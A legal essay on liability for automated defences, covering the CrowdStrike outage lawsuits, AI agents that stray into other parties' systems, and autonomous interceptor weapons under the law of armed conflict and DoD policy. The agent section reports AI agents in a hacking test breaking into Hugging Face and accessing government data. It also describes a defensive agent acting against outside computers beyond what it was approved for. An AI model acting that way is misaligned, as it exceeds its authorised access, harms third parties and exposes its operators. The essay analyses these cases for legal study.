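Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that machine-speed defence undermines existing law because concepts such as sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent. Haataja disagrees, and finds that the core legal issues are not new. His view is more convincing when applied to states. A state that switches on a system has acted, and another state can complain about the effects without proving that an official intended them. Intent is a much greater obstacle in domestic law against hacking.

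### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Defensive software can do major damage even when it acts only on the computers it protects. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to help its Falcon software recognise new threats. The update required the component that checks for threats to read 21 pieces of data, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the component tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed.

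CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices had crashed by then. Many could not start properly, so they could not receive the correction, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines grounded flights.

Falcon failed while carrying out routine checks. It did not mistake anything for a threat, so this was not a false activation like McAfee's in 2010. A test of how often Falcon wrongly identified attacks would not have revealed the fault. A hospital or court that looks only at a product's precision will miss this kind of risk.

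Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and puts its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CrowdStrike replied that other airlines had recovered much faster and that Delta's own systems were to blame for the delay. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of the case to continue, including these claims:

- *Gross negligence.* In Georgia this means failing to take even the slight care that a careless person would take. Delta says that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault. If so, the precaution would have cost almost nothing, and under Judge Hand's formula its omission would be very hard to defend.
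- *Computer trespass.* Delta says that it had turned off automatic updates and that CrowdStrike installed this one anyway. The Georgia statute requires proof that the defendant knew it was using a computer without authority, and meant to interfere with it in some way.
- *Fraud, in part.* Delta may pursue a claim that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an unauthorised "back door" into its computers.

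The ruling let the claims proceed but did not decide whether any of them was true. The contract limits what CrowdStrike has to pay, but Georgia courts generally do not let such a limit protect a company from its own gross negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer said after the ruling that Georgia law would at worst limit the damages to single-digit millions of dollars. A finding of gross rather than ordinary negligence could therefore increase the damages by hundreds of millions.

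The CFAA would have been of little use to Delta, because it does not allow civil claims for the negligent design of software. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim by stranded travellers against CrowdStrike, holding that the federal law that deregulated airlines preempted it. The travellers had no contract with CrowdStrike and no say in which security software their airline used, much like a patient whose hospital disconnects a server.

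### When an AI agent enters somebody else's system

The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking test was one of several such incidents. In September 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the SEC, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. None of these incidents was a counterstrike, but a defensive agent could stray in the same way, and its victims would have the same difficulty proving intent.

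Raghavan and colleagues describe how an AI agent defending a company's network might act against a computer outside it. An attacker takes over a machine inside the network. The agent examines that machine as it would any other, follows the attacker's connection out of the network, and takes defensive measures against a third party's computer. The company had approved those measures only for its own machines.

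An agent's autonomy is unlikely to protect the company from liability in negligence, where a court can ask why the company let the agent reach outside computers at all. Liability is less certain under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whose main offences require intentional access or intentional damage. One offence covers reckless damage, and another covers damage without proof of fault about the damage, but both require the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally. The civil claim depends on the same offences, so it also fails if nobody intended the access.

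In its counterstrike, the shop meant to disable a computer without the owner's permission, and was mistaken only about who the owner was. By contrast, a company that tells a model to attack a practice system has permission for everything it means to happen. If the model then breaks into another company's computers, the testers still intended only authorised hacking. A court that transferred that intention to the other company's computers would be treating a lawful aim as an unlawful one.

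An agent that "accessed" data did not necessarily break in, since the Census Bureau and the SEC publish a great deal of data for anyone to use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though he did so in return for a bribe. Most courts would probably ask whether an agent got past a barrier, such as a password, rather than whether its operator would have approved of its purpose. A failed attempt is also an offence, but only if somebody intended the crime.

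A claimant could also try to prove intent in other ways. Someone who strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it, so a company that turned off its agent's logs to avoid learning which computers it accessed would risk being treated as knowing. What people learned after they switched the program on could also matter, as in *Quoine*. A company that receives a complaint and leaves its agent running for hours will struggle to argue that it did not intend the access that followed.

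Another solution is to attribute an intention to the program, as Ayres and Balkin propose. Applied to the CFAA, their presumption that programs intend foreseeable consequences would help an innocent owner recover cleanup costs. It would be harsh in a criminal case, because an engineer could face prison for a foreseeable intrusion that she had tried to prevent.

Without some such change, a victim who acts quickly may be worse off in court than one who doesn't. Suppose a company notices an agent in its network within minutes, shuts it out and spends $300,000 to find out what it read. Under the CFAA, the cost of responding to an offence is a loss, but the company must first show that an offence took place. In negligence cases, courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. The company would have had a stronger claim if it had noticed nothing until the agent destroyed its equipment.

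A civil rule could close this gap without changing the criminal offences by making whoever runs an agent pay the reasonable cost of its intrusions, without proof of intent. The operator is usually in the best position to restrict which computers the agent can reach. But the rule would need an exception for agents that someone else has hijacked, or at least a right to recover the money from the hijacker. Otherwise the hospital in the earlier example, whose server attacked the shop without its knowledge, might have to pay even though it was also a victim.

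## Weapons that intercept attacks automatically

Navies have let some guns fire without a person's approval since about 1980, because a missile close to a ship leaves too little time to ask for it. In wartime, the law on such guns focuses mainly on the commanders who use them, not on owners or manufacturers.

### From radar contact to shot

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many American and allied warships, fires up to 75 rounds a second. In automatic mode, it works roughly like this:

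1. A search radar detects an object and measures its speed and direction.
2. The computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its speed falls within a preset range, and whether its path could bring it to the ship.
3. If so, a second radar tracks the object, and the gun opens fire when it comes within range.
4. The radar follows both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until the threat has gone.

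A sailor can stop the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, at any point but does not approve each burst. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, and an officer who needed three seconds to read the screen and approve firing would use most of that time. A missile flying at 800 metres per second would cover the same distance in under two seconds. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

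The trigger is fairly good at excluding civilians, because airliners do not skim the waves at 300 metres per second. It is worse at excluding harmless objects. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips, to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but hurt nobody.

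The Patriot, a land-based missile battery, protects a much larger area against both aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object by speed, height and path. It also sends an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each launch, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. The crew usually has more time than a ship's crew, but has more kinds of object to tell apart.

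### What the rules of armed conflict require

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so being defensive does not exempt an interceptor from the rules on attacks.

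The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An incoming missile is plainly a military objective, and nobody is on board, so the main danger is that the system mistakes something else for a missile. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Bullets that miss and wreckage from a hit can fall on civilians, and this risk is much greater in a harbour than in mid-ocean.

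Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

These rules protect civilians but not allied aircrew, so mistakenly shooting down a friendly aircraft is usually handled through military discipline and safety inquiries, even though the same identification error could kill civilians on an airliner.

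Article 36 of the Protocol applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, and requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. For an automatic gun, the reviewers need to know how its trigger responds to airliners, fishing boats and decoys. They might conclude that automatic mode is lawful in open sea but not beside a busy airport, which is useful only if the officer who controls the mode is told. States don't have to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. The public therefore can't read why a navy's lawyers approved the speed limits in a gun's computer, although it can read why the SEC approved a 7 per cent trigger for the stock market.

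### The decision to switch on automatic mode

International courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable person could have expected at the time. In *Prosecutor v. Galić* (2003), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this the reasonable-commander test. Like the American test for police use of force in *Graham*, it excludes hindsight.

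When a gun fires in automatic mode, no commander has weighed any information about the particular target. The last person to make a decision was the officer who switched the mode on, so the test has to apply to that decision. The question is whether a reasonable commander, knowing what was then known about the threat, the civilian traffic and the system's faults, would have switched it on with those settings and for that long. Article 57 supports this reading because it covers people who "plan or decide upon" an attack. *Barnes* similarly allows American courts to look beyond the two seconds before a police officer fired.

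Suppose one captain receives warning of a missile launch and sets the ship's gun to automatic for ten minutes, covering only the direction of the threat. Another captain leaves a gun on automatic for a week, covering every direction, near an airport's approach path. If each gun hits a light aircraft, the first captain may have a good defence and the second almost certainly does not. The captain's duty also continues while the gun is on automatic. If air traffic control reroutes flights towards the first ship, its captain has to narrow the gun's sector or take back control.

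Moving the test back like this is open to a serious objection, because proportionality compares civilian harm with the advantage from a particular attack, and a commander who switches on a system for a week cannot know what attacks it will make. If the whole week counted as one attack, a lawyer could weigh the loss of one airliner against the benefit of every missile intercepted that week. The test must therefore permit automatic mode only for a period and an area in which the commander can roughly foresee what the weapon will hit.

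A navy can discipline a captain for leaving a defensive weapon's automatic mode off, even though the law of armed conflict does not punish a commander for failing to defend his own ship. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The Navy reprimanded the captain, who retired early.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

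On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the British board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

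The crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile on the screen. They challenged the object electronically and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little instruction on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

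A person approved this launch, but the approval added little because the crew had almost no information beyond what the software had. The same weakness made some of Michigan's human reviews of fraud findings so poor. A minute would have been enough time to radio somebody who knew more about the situation.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, officers ordered the launchers from standby to ready to prepare to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, this order caused it to launch, although the officers thought they still had to decide whether to fire.

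The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Counting only these nine and the two aircraft, about 82 per cent of the engagements were correct. The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which gave the units millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very small error rate could produce a shootdown. A hospital's security software has the same problem when harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

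The board found three faults and proposed remedies for each:

- IFF had performed very poorly. It wanted the equipment fixed and safe corridors for returning aircraft.
- Air defence units did not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". It wanted better links between them.
- The Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not make. It wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to match.

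Giving operators more control will not work unless the symbol they see also changes, because operators who see the same symbol will usually press the same button.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had an automated combat system, Aegis, but people decided to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew knew about the missile attack on the USS Stark a year earlier.

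The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew had told the captain. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The wrong code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport, where an operator had left his equipment pointed. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. Fogarty blamed stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. He also recommended changes to the displays, which did not show altitude clearly.

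The Vincennes crew misread correct data from their computer, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait trusted a computer that was wrong. A fixed trigger that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, but not the Tornado. The two cases don't show whether people or machines are better in general, but the Vincennes case does show that requiring human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving is frightened and relies on bad reports.

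The trigger formula shows roughly how certain the captain needed to be. If firing wrongly would kill 290 people and failing to fire at a real attacker would kill 37, as on the Stark, firing saves lives on average only if the probability of an attack exceeds 290/327, or about 89 per cent. Proportionality does not compare deaths in this way, and no captain could have known the number of passengers. Still, the required certainty is clearly high near a civilian air route and may be quite low against a fast object just above the waves.

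The Navy disciplined nobody. Admiral William Crowe, the highest-ranking US military officer, concluded that the captain had acted reasonably on the information he received. That conclusion depends on considering only the information he received, whereas *Galić* refers to the information that was available, which included the correct altitude on the ship's own equipment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

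### The American exemption for supervised defences

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Phalanx in automatic mode meets this definition even with a sailor watching. The directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" if its design lets the operator intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".

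All autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Paragraph 1.2.d(2) exempts a weapon from this senior review if it meets these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
- It selects and engages only materiel, meaning equipment.
- It provides local defence against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks".
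- It protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

A saturation attack sends more weapons than a crew can deal with individually. If 20 missiles arrive within 30 seconds and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, approving one shot per missile would take 100 seconds. The first version of the directive expressly ruled out selecting humans as targets. The later version's limit to materiel also largely rules out a gun that shoots at people, but it is less clear about crewed aircraft, which are equipment with people inside.

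The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review that covers the law of war. Its developers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but the directive adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". It therefore accepts some false activations so that the weapon misses fewer threats.

This exemption is sensible for the Phalanx, which has been in use for decades. It is more doubtful for a Patriot battery guarding an air base, which also seems to qualify, because Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The 2023 text also extends the exemption to networked defence, where the weapon may be some distance from the installation it protects. A separate paragraph exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is neither time-critical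 nor a saturation attack. The argument for letting these weapons fire before a person can act is weaker, because a missed threat endangers a machine instead of a crew.

### Changes to the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the memorandum requires annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text seems to have been made public by early December.

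A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn that a rushed update could lead to more friendly fire. The memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which Gallego feared would mean less testing. He also warned that an adversary could trick a badly tested weapon into hitting allied troops or local civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. A trigger that responds to speed and path can be fooled this way, as happened by accident with the chaff near the Missouri.

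Congress may restrict what the Pentagon can change. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law. It would also require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. A new database would collect failures and near misses. The database may be the most useful part for defensive weapons, since near misses are much more common than shootdowns and kill nobody. However, the same year's Pentagon budget request would cut two thirds of the funding for the office responsible for realistic testing.

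Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself and the operator can only interrupt it. An officer who confused the two might wait for an approval request that never comes.

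### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

Since the 2010s, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. It works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Three positions dominated the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026):

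- The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.
- Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The conference gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. It did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and it put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the last night. A draft from about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the states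 had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, thinks supporters of a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. They could do so without Russia or the United States, as other states did when they banned landmines in 1997, but the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out.

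### How far "defensive" can stretch

Many supporters of a treaty do not want to ban the Phalanx. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits on their targets, their area and duration of operation, and the situations in which commanders use them. People would also have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. The ICRC renewed its call for rules in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (October 2026).

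A ship's anti-missile gun can meet these limits easily. It shoots at missiles within a mile or two, while an attack is likely, and usually with few civilians nearby. Banning it would lead to sailors' deaths and protect hardly anyone. The limits also help a commander pass the reasonable-commander test, because they make the weapon's effects easier to foresee.

Defensive weapons do not always have these limits. A ship's defence zone moves with it, and the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters when it fired. A gun that guards a border by shooting anyone who approaches is also defensive, but its targets, unlike missiles, may be refugees or soldiers trying to surrender. A battery could also trace an incoming rocket to its launcher and automatically shell that spot, which might be a schoolyard. This resembles automatic hack-back between states, because the harm falls at the apparent source of the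 attack rather than on the weapon in flight.

States that rely on these weapons can reply that strict limits would help an attacker, who could use a crewed aircraft or strike when automatic mode is off. The first concern is fairly weak, because crewed aircraft are usually slower than the fastest missiles and the defending crew often has a minute or more to identify them. The second is stronger, and it supports letting commanders switch automatic mode on quickly when a warning arrives rather than leaving it on all the time.

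Many cheap attack drones fly at about 50 metres per second, which is also a normal speed for a light aircraft, so speed no longer distinguishes a weapon from a civilian plane. But at that speed they take 30 seconds to cover 1.5 kilometres, six times as long as the missile in the earlier example. A person may have time to check a single drone through a camera before the gun fires, but probably not 50 drones arriving together.
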